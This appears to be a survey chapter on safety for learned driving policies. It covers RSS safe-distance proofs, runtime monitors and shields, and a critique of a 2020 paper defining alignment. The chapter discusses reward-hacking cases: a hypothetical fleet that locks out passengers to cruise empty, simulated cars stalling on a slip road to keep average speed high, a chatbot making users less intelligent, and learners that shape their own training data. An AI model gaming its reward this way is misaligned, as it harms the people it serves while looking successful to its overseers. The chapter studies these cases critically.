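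A formula can be precise and still express the wrong rule. Zhang, Yu and colleagues give one example which requires that whenever the car enters an intersection, the light is eventually green. A car that runs a red light satisfies this formula as long as the light turns green later. The designers also have to choose a weight for each rule, because the formulas alone do not determine how the rules trade off.

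Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a mathematical model of a vehicle's speed and position. They prove that every control choice the model allows is safe, as long as the controller acts at least once in every interval of a set length. Software then converts the model into a monitor, a formula that compares the situation before and after each choice with what the model allows. The monitor also measures how far each choice falls inside or outside the allowed range. When several conditions must all hold, it uses the smallest margin.

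The car receives only its ordinary reward while it stays within the model. Outside it, the monitor adds a negative reward that grows with the violation. Qian and Mitsch give no bonus for extra margin because it could make the car too cautious. They acknowledge that whether safety takes priority still depends on the relative size of the two rewards, so they provide functions that rescale the penalty. One, meant to penalise violations strongly, cubes the measured amount. This turns a violation of 2 into 8 but a violation of 0.5 into 0.125, so whether cubing raises or lowers the penalty for a small violation depends on the units. The monitor may also mix units, such as those of acceleration and speed, and it can register a violation when the brakes are better than the model assumed.

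The proof covers the choices the model allows. A policy trained on the resulting reward can still choose other actions and incur the penalty, unless separate software checks each action before the car carries it out.

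## Keeping safety rules outside the learned policy

In the double-merge experiment, the learned policy decided what the car should try to do, and a planner with no learned components worked out the movements. The planner had to obey hard constraints, which are conditions that no trajectory may break, however much reward it would bring. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed this division in their 2016 paper because a reward function would need an enormous accident penalty to keep the car safe without such constraints.

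### Desires and trajectories

The learned part gives the planner a set of "desires":

- a target speed;
- a target position across the road, which can be the centre of one of four lanes or the line between two of them;
- a label for every other car nearby: give way to it, take way from it, or keep an offset from it.

As a formula, the whole policy is

$$\pi_\theta=\pi^{(T)}\circ\pi^{(D)}_\theta$$

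The learned function π^(D) turns the situation into desires, and the planner π^(T) turns the desires into a trajectory. Training changes only θ, the parameters of π^(D), so it cannot weaken the planner's constraints.

The planner represents a one-second trajectory as ten positions, a tenth of a second apart, and assigns it a cost for departing from the desires. Driving at the wrong speed or away from the target position raises the cost. For a car labelled "give way", the cost depends on when the two cars would reach the point where their paths cross. If the automated car would get there at time *t* and the other car at time *t*′, the cost is *t*′ − *t* + 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The cost is therefore 0.3 if the automated car arrives 0.2 seconds after the other car, and zero if it arrives at least half a second after. "Take way" swaps the two cars' roles in this formula, and "offset"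 penalises paths that come close to each other.

The planner adds up these costs with weights, so doing well on one can make up for doing badly on another, but nothing can make up for violating a hard constraint. The planner rejects any trajectory that leaves the road or comes close to another car's predicted position at nearly the same time, then picks the remaining one with the lowest total cost. If the learned policy outputs "take way" for a lorry and the gap is too small, the car should miss its merge instead of hitting the lorry. The reward therefore only has to cover merging, smoothness and comfort.

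With ten other cars, the learned policy must still choose among 413,343 combinations of labels and lane positions, even before it chooses a speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split this choice into a series of small decisions, which they call an option graph. The policy first decides whether the car is already in the merging area or still approaching it, and then whether to change lane. If it decides to change, it can go, stay, or "push" by driving on the lane marking. It then chooses whether to speed up or slow down, and finally labels the other cars one at a time. This also reduces an episode from 250 decisions to 20 to 30, because two or three seconds are enough to judge a label once the car has committed to a lane change.

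Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published videos of this demonstration but no success or collision rates, so it shows that engineers can build such a system but not how safely the system drives.

The constraints also rely on predictions of where other cars will go, and they cover only one second. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 17 metres in a second but needs 35 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A trajectory could therefore stay clear of other cars for the whole second and still end too close to one of them to stop in time. RSS, which Mobileye published a year later, addresses this by assuming the worst reasonable behaviour from other cars instead of predicting their most likely behaviour.

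### Five rules and a safe distance

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five rules:

1. Don't hit a car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
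5. Avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

They then turn the rules into mathematics. For the first rule, they ask how much room a car needs if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the rear car is accelerating at that moment and takes some time to react. The safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

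The symbols have these meanings:

- *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts braking.
- *a*_accel is the most the rear car may accelerate during that delay.
- *b*_min is the least braking the rear car must then apply.
- *b*_max is the hardest braking it assumes the front car can manage.
- The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

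Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 4, and the front car can brake at 8. During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is close to the two-second gap that some driver-assistance systems use. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance would be 65.4 metres.

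An early version of the paper made the minimum safe distance slightly too long. It assumed that the rear car travelled at its final speed for the whole response time, when the car was still accelerating. This added ½*a*_accel ρ², or 0.25 metres in the example, so the error was on the safe side. The later version has the correct formula. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) credits Thusitha Parakrama, an engineer at Mobis Parts Europe, with finding the mistake.

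When two cars drive towards each other, both have to stop, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. At the same speeds, with both cars braking at 4 metres per second squared, it is about 131 metres. RSS requires the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. On curved roads, it measures positions along and across the lane, so the formulas for straight roads still apply.

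### Why the rear car never hits the front car

A situation is "dangerous" when the distance between the cars is less than the safe distance. The rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a*_accel during the response time, and after that it must brake at no less than *b*_min while the situation is dangerous. If it has stopped, it must not start again until the distance is safe.

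The formula uses only the cars' final positions, so the proof first has to rule out a collision before they stop. RSS assumes that the front car's maximum braking is harder than the rear car's minimum braking. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is therefore slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. This means the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end, and the safe distance keeps it above zero at both.

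The rest of the proof is by induction:

1. When the rear car first sets off, the situation is not dangerous, because the rules forbid it to set off otherwise.
2. As long as the situation is not dangerous, there is no collision, since the distance would have to become unsafe first.
3. At the moment the distance becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room to stop, and the proper response uses that room.
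4. The response ends when the distance is safe again, or when the car has stopped and waits until it is safe. Either way, the car is back in a situation that is not dangerous, and the argument repeats.

The car never has to look further ahead than this, because a check made now covers the whole future. It can also check each neighbouring car separately. If it can safely accelerate at 1 metre per second squared with respect to one car but must brake at 4 with respect to another, it brakes at 4. This works because the requirements never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that they could conflict if a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, since the car in front might be braking at the same time.

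People can make mistakes in such proofs, so Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the argument with software. They described the cars' decisions and motion in a formal language and used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine the two. The central fact in their proof is that the rear car, braking at its minimum rate, would always stop behind the point where the front car would stop if it braked at its maximum rate. They proved safety for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. They also proved that the distances are minimal, meaning that starting even slightly closer can lead to a collision in the worst case.

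The proof covers only movement along the lane. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement to future research because a car can reverse its sideways direction without first stopping. Their model also leaves out tyre friction. They translated the verified rules into Python and proved the translation correct, assuming for simplicity that a computer stores numbers exactly.

They also generated the kind of monitor that Qian and Mitsch turned into a reward. In one simulated test, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and a proper response then would have prevented the collision that followed.

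### Attaching the rules to a learned driver

Proving that a neural network obeys RSS would be very hard, so Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, recommends a "simplex architecture" instead. A complex controller, such as a learned policy, drives most of the time. A decision module checks the safe distances and, when the car is about to violate one, hands control to a simple controller that carries out only the proper responses. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same arrangement but returns control to the complex controller only once there is some margin, which should stop the car from switching back and forth.

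The guarantee depends only on the decision module and the simple controller, which are small enough to verify, so nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. But it covers only the kinds of traffic situation for which somebody has written and proved a rule. Hasuo expects a complete set of rules to take enormous effort. In any other situation, the learned policy drives as well as it can, without a guarantee. Hasuo notes that proper responses can be harsh, so a learned policy that constantly drove up to the limit would be unpleasant to ride with.

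In reinforcement learning, a "shield" does a similar job. Engineers build a simplified model of the world and calculate in advance which actions would still let the car stay safe. Suppose a car is driving at 15 metres per second, 30 metres from a stationary lorry, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 28.1 metres to stop. Another half second at the same speed would leave only 22.5 metres, so the shield blocks every action except braking. The calculation is difficult because there are so many possible situations. With ten other cars, each at one of 100 positions and 20 speeds, there are about 10³³ combinations, while RSS needs only ten checks for the same cars.

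Online reachability checks run while the car is driving. In the method of Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, software calculates everywhere that other road users could go without breaking the laws of physics or the main traffic rules. These areas grow quickly. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s² could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch of road after one second, and in a 20-metre stretch after two. Few long plans would avoid all of these areas, so the software verifies only the beginning of the plan, together with a fallback trajectory that brings the car to safety. If it cannot verify the next plan in time, the car follows the last verified fallback. As in the RSS proof, the car starts with a safe option and replaces it only with another safe one.

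| Method | What it checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 planner | Predicted positions of other cars over the next second | The planner chooses another trajectory |
| RSS in a simplex architecture | Distance to each road user, by formula | The car makes the proper response |
| Shield | Whether an action leaves a way to stay safe in a model | The shield blocks or replaces the action |
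| Online reachability | The plan and a fallback, against everywhere others could legally go | The car follows the last verified fallback |

Reachability checks can account for the particular shape of a junction, which a general formula may handle too cautiously, but the car has to repeat the calculation continuously. Strauss and Mitsch's monitors avoid this because the difficult reasoning is done before the drive, and the car only has to evaluate a formula on the road. All the methods in the table still need assumptions about what other people will do.

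### When brakes, roads and sensors differ from the model

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than assumed. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. It then stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and a rear car that started at the safe distance and braked at its minimum of 4 would hit it at about 23 kilometres per hour. The rear car could avoid this by braking harder, but the theorem no longer guarantees that this will be enough.

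*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how well a car can know these numbers. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the research and employed Weast. Most cars cannot brake at much more than 1 *g* (9.8 metres per second squared), but better tyres or brakes can raise the limit, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes allow. The rear car's brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. The two cars may also have different grip on the same road, for instance if the front car brakes on a cleared track while the rear car is on ice.

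They calculated the safe distance for a range of conditions, with both cars at 25 metres per second. Some of their results, in metres, are:

| Front car's maximum braking | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 *g* (ice) | 0.3–0.4 *g* | 0.6–1.0 *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 *g* | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| Above 1 *g* | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

A single setting that covered all these conditions would make a car leave a 727-metre gap on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry roads or hills that may be icy, and proving safety within each. The car would choose a set based on the evidence it has. Near freezing, for example, it would allow for ice on a bridge before detecting any. The proofs remain exact, but the car can still choose the wrong set, and the probability of that has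 to be estimated statistically.

They also found a case in which the formula itself gives too short a distance. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared follows a lorry that can manage only 4, with both at 20 metres per second and the other values as before. The formula requires no gap because the car can stop in a much shorter distance. But the lorry starts braking half a second earlier, and the car gets 1.9 metres closer before its speed drops below the lorry's. With a smaller gap, the car would hit the lorry, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's.

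This does not contradict the original proof, which assumes that the front vehicle can brake harder. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for the missing case. Engineers could instead keep the original formula and treat the lorry as if it could brake at 8, but the required gap would then be 12.8 metres. Hasuo describes proved rules as permanent assets that people could use for decades. The theorems are permanent, but someone still has to check that their conditions hold each time they are used.

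The guarantee also depends on correct information about the surroundings. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 1 metre per second, the calculated safe distance in the first example is 2.6 metres too short. A safe-distance rule is also of little use when the software misidentifies what is in front of the car, as the Uber car in Tempe repeatedly did with a pedestrian before the collision.

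Perception can still fail, and showing that dangerous failures are rare enough again requires statistics on rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect this to be manageable for two reasons. First, engineers can test new perception software on old recordings, which they can't do with a new driving policy because it changes how other people behave. Second, the car can have at least two independent sensing systems. If two such systems each fail dangerously in one hour out of about 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. On this basis, they estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to meet their target of one fatality per billion hours.

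The estimate depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If 1 percent of each system's failures came from a cause that also disabled the other, such as heavy rain, joint failures would be more than 300 times as frequent as the target allows. Koopman and colleagues doubt that repeated measurements can always reduce sensor errors to such low rates, because a car has to react within fractions of a second.

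"Perception contracts" are one way to account for imperfect sensors in a safety proof. Researchers set a limit on a neural network's error and prove that the car is safe as long as the error stays within it. According to Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, they can then give a statistical guarantee of how well the network keeps to that limit. Under RSS, a car that might misjudge a distance by a metre could add a metre to its gap.

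### Causing an accident and having one

RSS is meant to ensure that a car does not cause an accident, but other drivers can still hit it. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman objects to robotaxi companies that judge their safety mainly by crashes in which their own car was at fault. This gives them less incentive to avoid other crashes. For instance, if a robotaxi learned to notice drivers who are about to run a red light, the company's main safety figure would not improve. Koopman adds that blame is a poor basis for engineering because several people can share it and American states divide it in different ways.

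Mobileye's *paving the way toward safer roads for all* accepts that good judgement means avoiding accidents, "not merely avoiding blame", and the fifth rule requires the same. But that rule is much harder to define precisely than a following distance, and the guarantee of not being at fault does not generally depend on it.

Mobileye has since added a statistical requirement. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask that a car's mean time between failures at least match the human record, and that the car avoid "unreasonable risk". This numerical target is far weaker than the thousandfold improvement they wanted in 2017. The new requirement answers Koopman's objection only if a crash that somebody else caused, but the car could have avoided, counts as a failure.

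Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, raise a different objection after translating part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations. RSS checks each pair of vehicles separately, so a car is responsible only for collisions that involve itself. It could brake repeatedly for no reason, make the car behind do the same, and cause a third car to hit the second. In their logic, a car that deliberately contributes to such an accident when it could refrain counts as bringing it about, so they conclude that RSS permits behavior it should forbid.

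Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example is convincing, but their formal result does not cover all of RSS. They left out the fourth and fifth rules as too vague to formalise, and the fifth could be read as forbidding exactly this behaviour. If so, the problem is that the fifth rule is not precise enough for their logic. Pairwise checks make RSS quick to compute, but they also make it hard to express responsibility for a chain of events.

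### Choosing the numbers

The values in the formula determine how cautious the car is, and a more cautious car takes up more road space. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time in the first example. The last column is the number of cars that could pass along a lane in an hour if each were five metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

| Change | Safe distance at 20 m/s | Cars per hour |
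|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Response time of 0.3 s instead of 0.5 s | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

Leaving enough room for every possible front car would reduce the lane's capacity by more than a third. Expecting the rear car to brake harder saves the most space, but it makes stops rougher and the result worse on a slippery road. Mathematics can show what follows from each choice but not which is right, so designers still face the trade-off between safety and progress that they struggle to put into a reward. Here, though, the numbers have a physical meaning. A regulator can debate whether cars should allow for braking at 8 or 10 metres per second squared more easily than whether the penalty for a collision should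 be 100 points or 300.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, and allow for different ones on wet or icy roads. The main standard, IEEE 2846, published in 2022, does not set them. According to IEEE's working group, it defines, for a set of traffic scenarios, a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find and check suitable values for those assumptions. The working group warns that following the guide "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

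In May, IEEE (2026) published an amendment to the standard. IEEE says the amendment covers additional lane-change scenarios and types of road user. A company can use the standard to show that it has considered the right assumptions. But an engineering standard is compulsory only when a law, regulator or contract requires it, and a company that chooses its own values for the assumptions can choose permissive ones.

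### The dispute over provably safe cars

In September 2024, the LessWrong forum post *proveably safe self driving cars* started an argument about the value of safety proofs for self-driving cars. It proposed building a guarantee in layers, starting with verified low-level software and sensors with known failure rates, then adding a simple program that keeps a neural network within the RSS rules. The post originally stated that if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

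One critic replied that this was plainly untrue. The road might be more slippery than the car estimated, the software might misread the layout of a junction, or an obstacle might force cars off the marked road. The critic also objected that RSS assumes pedestrians behave reasonably, which real ones often don't. On this view, the RSS proof applies to a simplified world, and the difficult part is extending it to real streets.

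The author answered that the RSS paper does cover pedestrians, because it requires a car to be able to stay at least 50 centimetres from them by responding properly. A car that drives responsibly can still hit somebody who jumps out in front of it, and the author had meant only that the car would not be to blame. The post now says the cars will not "cause" accidents, rather than "have" them, and lists further conditions, such as that no pedestrian leaps into the road. The critic was right about the original sentence, and the corrected one is much closer to what RSS proves.

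In the comments, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected more generally that a car in the open world will meet things its designers never considered, such as toddlers, kangaroos or new kinds of scooter, and that no method can guarantee it will recognise them as unfamiliar. He suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The author adopted the phrase for the title. Dietterich also stressed that safety must be maintained after cars are on the road, including by investigating near misses, and that budget cuts and staff turnover can undermine it.

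Another commenter doubted that a verified program could usefully supervise a neural network, because either it would restrict the car too much for it to drive well, or nobody would be able to prove that the actions it allowed were safe. The proofs and the 40-metre gap show that a program can avoid both problems when the car is following another on a dry road. The objection is much stronger on a street lined with parked cars. If a child could step out two metres ahead, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in time only below about 11 kilometres per hour. Any rule that allows a higher speed depends on the assumption that no child will step out, and somebody has to decide where that assumption is reasonable.

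## Separating strategic harm from side effects: the 2020 reformulation

A fleet of automated cars could keep every RSS distance and still be useless. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, imagine a company that trains a passable driver from recorded data, puts it into millions of cars, and then lets reinforcement learning improve it on real roads. The reward is

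$$R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c$$

The safety term *R_s* is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. The usefulness term *R_u* penalises driving below the legal speed, and the comfort term *R_c* penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The weights *c* are well balanced.

Suppose the designers of a self-driving fleet reward cars for driving at the legal speed, avoiding accidents and keeping jerk low, but forget to reward them for carrying people. The cars could score extremely well by stopping to let their passengers out, locking their doors, and cruising the motorways empty at exactly the legal speed, with no accidents and hardly any jerk.

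No choice of weights would make a car that stops for passengers score higher than an empty car cruising at the speed limit, because none of the three terms can rise above zero and the empty car scores almost exactly zero on all of them. A reward for completed trips would remove the incentive to drive empty, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a strong enough optimiser will find another gap in the reward, however many obvious terms the designers add. Their evidence is the success of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. That success shows how well such optimisers can search, but not that every reward has a gap. The story also assumes that the driving policy controls the door locks, which real designers could prevent. Still, the cars that Pan and colleagues trained in simulation did something similar when they waited on the slip road indefinitely to keep the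 average speed up.

### The usual definition of alignment

To define the problem, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduce a verifier, *R_a*, which looks at a whole sequence of states and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable to humans and 0 if it is not. A policy produces a δ-aligned distribution if the verifier accepts its sequences with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

$$P\bigl[R_a(\bar s)=1\bigr]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

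A reward function is an (ε, δ)-aligned objective if every policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible produces a δ-aligned distribution.

The bold and cautious merge policies illustrate how ε and δ work. Suppose they are the only policies available, the verifier rejects only collisions, and δ is 0.0005. With a collision penalty of 300, the cautious policy earns 0.54 and the bold one 0.51. If ε is 0.01, only the cautious policy is close enough to the best to count, and the reward is aligned. If ε is 0.05, the bold policy counts too. It crashes in 0.1 percent of merges, twice what δ allows, so the same reward is now misaligned. A larger ε is therefore a stricter test of the reward, because it allows for training that stops short of the best policy.

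In a remark, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that almost any reward becomes aligned if the designer adds a huge penalty for whatever the verifier rejects:

$$R \;\to\; R + c\,(R_a - 1)$$

A sequence keeps its old reward unless the verifier rejects it, in which case it loses *c* points. The paper concludes that the difficulty is writing the verifier, because people have an intuitive idea of which drives are acceptable but nobody knows how to turn it into an efficient program.

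If ordinary rewards differ by at most *B*, and at least one policy never produces a rejected sequence, then any *c* above (*B* + ε)/δ is large enough. For *B* = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁹, that is a little over two billion. The 2016 paper found this kind of penalty too noisy to train with, so training remains a difficulty even if the verifier can be written down.

### Drivers who lose their jobs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues believe that most descriptions of the alignment problem amount to this definition with ε and δ both zero, and they consider that version useless. Suppose the cars work exactly as intended, professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. A verifier that looks far enough ahead would reject those sequences, so the cars' reward would count as misaligned. Any labour-saving machine could have the same effect, so by that standard, they argue, all technology is unsafe.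 They compare the unrest with the methane from cattle and the carbon dioxide from engines, which nobody regards as failures of AI.

They therefore separate two kinds of harm. Harm is "strategic" if the learner changes the world while optimising its reward, as the fleet does when it empties its cars. It is "agnostic" if it is a later side effect of a finished system. Their example of agnostic harm is binge viewing, which they trace to Netflix's recommendations. In their account, the system only learned what viewers liked, and the habit developed after its release.

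A simpler way to keep unemployment out of the definition is to have the verifier judge only the driving. But this narrower verifier has access only to the outcome, so it can't distinguish harm that the learner gained by causing from harm that was merely a side effect. The new definition would have to make that distinction to be worth having.

### Alignment inside a simulator

The new definition depends on a "buffered environment", in practice a simulator. The policy receives the same kinds of observation and chooses from the same actions as in the real world, but the underlying state is simplified. A learner is δ-non-strategic if it learns in a buffered environment and produces a policy that is δ-aligned there. If that policy later does harm on real roads, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues class the harm as a "butterfly effect" or as malicious use, neither of which they consider an AI problem.

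This definition fits the unemployed drivers, since a traffic simulator has no labour market, but it fits other cases badly. A verifier could accept the Tartu policies' reliance on other cars to make room, because it did no harm in simulation. If the same habit caused a crash on a real street, that crash would belong in the same category as methane and unemployment under the definition, even though it is a driving error that the policy learned in training.

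The definition also leaves out the idea that motivated it, because it does not mention whether the learner changed anything or gained by doing so. A clumsy policy that crashes in one simulated merge out of a thousand fails the test for δ = 0.0001 and so does not qualify as non-strategic, even though its only fault is poor driving. The definition describes a policy that behaves acceptably in simulation, which is useful to know about a car but is a different property from not being strategic.

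### Why any imitation policy passes

The main theorem in the 2020 paper is that "learning from data", which includes imitation learning, is non-strategic. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Take a fixed set of recorded pairs (*x*, *y*), such as a traffic scene and what the human driver did next, and treat each pair as a state of the buffered environment.
2. The environment picks pairs at random. The policy responds to each *x* with an action, and its reward depends on how well the action matches *y*.
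3. The action has no effect on which pair comes next, so every policy meets the same distribution of states.
4. The verifier sees states but not actions. If it accepts the recordings, it therefore accepts them whatever the policy does.

The proof is correct, but it holds for every policy, even one trained to do the opposite of every human driver. Suppose a recording shows a driver steering around a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road, and the network's output is to drive straight on. That output has no effect in the buffered environment. The verifier checks only the recorded scene and the human's careful swerve, and accepts both.

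Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the verifier can ignore actions without loss of generality. That is true on a road, where the next state shows the result of braking or swerving, but not for a shuffled set of recordings, where no state reflects what the policy did.

The 2020 paper uses the theorem to call most machine learning "safe" from the alignment problem, though it acknowledges that a car trained only on data could still lead to social unrest. Readers could easily take "safe" to mean more than the theorem proves. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who cowrote the paper, now use imitation as a leading example of misalignment. In 2026, they replaced the single objective with many separate requirements and did not cite the 2020 paper.

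The theorem does establish a narrower result, that a learner that trains once on fixed recordings cannot raise its score by changing the world, because nothing that happens afterwards affects its score. The fleet in the thought experiment could raise its score this way. But car companies train repeatedly. They deploy a network, record the traffic around it, and train the next version on those recordings.

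### Predictions that change the traffic

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions, such as traffic forecasts, affect what they predict. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe drivers leaving a concert who all take the route shown as fastest in an app and jam it, though nobody set out to manipulate anything.

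If θ stands for a model's parameters, the data after deployment come from a distribution *D*(θ) that depends on the model itself. The quantity that matters is then the performative risk, the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(Z;\theta)\bigr]$$

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate it with a biased coin, and their calculation also applies to a junction. Suppose a car predicts whether another driver will give way. Drivers who are slowing down give way 70 percent of the time, and those speeding up 30 percent. But the car edges forward when it expects a driver to give way, which makes the driver more likely to do so, and hangs back otherwise. For every 10 points that the prediction moves away from 50 percent, the true rate moves 2 points in the same direction. The table gives the results for drivers who are slowing down,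 and the results for those speeding up mirror them.

| Model | Predicted rate | True rate once deployed | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest error after deployment | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the predicted share of drivers who give way from 70 to 74 percent, then to 74.8, and eventually to 75, where it is accurate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. The model with the lowest error overstates how often drivers give way, but its predictions make the car drive more aggressively, which makes the other drivers more predictable.

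This captures the difference between agnostic and strategic learning better than the buffered environment does. Ordinary retraining treats each new batch of data as given and adapts to it. A learner that minimises performative risk accounts for its own influence on the data and uses it. Both learn from data, so the difference between them is not whether they learn from data or from experience. Kehrenberg and colleagues show that the whole process is a special case of the decision problems in reinforcement learning, with the choice of model as the action.

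Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model, and that it can fail to converge otherwise. In the junction example, each round of retraining cuts the distance from the stable prediction to a fifth of what it was. If the drivers' response were ten times as strong, each round would double that distance. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a large enough penalty on extreme predictions restores convergence even when the response is strong, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. The predictions then follow that part but generally have the wrong size. A fleet could also converge on unacceptable driving, such as bullying everyone else off the junction.

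### How a learner finds the incentive

A learner can have an incentive to change the world without ever acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a small prediction task to test when learners act on such incentives. The learner predicts two random numbers, and the best prediction for each is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent, which minimizes only the present loss, almost never exploited this.

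They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss function stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often sacrificed present accuracy to make later predictions easier, because selection favoured learners that had happened to improve their own future data.

A car company could add such a loop without noticing. If it tried several versions of the junction model in different cities and kept the one with the lowest error, it would choose the version that predicts 83 percent rather than the accurate one. Each version would have learned from recorded data, as the theorem requires.

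Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moves each learner between copies of the environment, so that other learners benefit from its changes. This largely worked in the small tests but not in a simulated news recommender. They add that influence on the data is often welcome. For example, a collision alert that works makes its own predictions false, because the driver brakes. Whether such influence is harmful depends on what people want, so defining strategic harm requires a judgement about that.

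### Watching three billion drives

Reinforcement learning in a simulator needs a different guarantee, because there the policy's actions do change what happens next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person who watches a simulated sequence can tell whether it is acceptable. If the person watches at least

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{\delta}$$

random sequences from a policy and accepts them all, the policy is δ-aligned in the simulator with confidence 1 − ν. The reasoning is the same as for accident-free test drives in the 2017 paper: a policy that fails more often than δ would get through all *m* sequences with a probability below ν.

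For 95 percent confidence, ν is 0.05 and log(1/ν) is about 3. The table assumes that each sequence lasts 25 seconds, as the double merge does.

| Acceptable failure rate δ | Sequences to watch | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 2 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 208 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 20,800 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 20.8 million hours |

The 2020 paper describes this check as computationally efficient, which is true for a failure rate of one in a hundred. At one in a billion, the rate in the 2016 argument, the check would take a thousand people more than ten years, with each working 2,000 hours a year.

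The human judges would also have to be nearly perfect. If they wrongly rejected one good sequence in a million, three billion sequences would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and the theorem requires none. Even with perfect judges, a policy that fails exactly once in a billion sequences would pass only 5 percent of the time, so a policy has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. The guarantee also covers only one policy, fixed in advance. If a company tested 20 policies, all just short of the target, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. Software could do the watching faster, but someone would have to write the verifier down.

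People can also miss problems no matter how many sequences they watch. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "the matrix problem", after the film, and illustrate it with a chatbot rewarded for making people happy. The chatbot learns that less intelligent people are happier and slowly makes its users less intelligent. If the simulator doesn't explicitly represent intelligence, nobody watching will notice. The locked-door fleet could go unnoticed in the same way, because a simulator that models cars but not their passengers would show only excellent driving.

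The guarantee covers only the simulator, and the same paper expresses doubt that anyone can build a good one for driving ("The simulator *is* the ceiling"). It concludes that real-world reinforcement learning is categorically "not safe", since even producing the sequences to check could hurt someone. That is a good reason not to let a fleet experiment freely, but it does not show that all learning on the road is dangerous, because a car could learn in small steps behind a safety layer of the kind Mobileye recommends. Such a layer would prevent collisions but not other harms, such as locked doors.

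### Rewards as incomplete contracts

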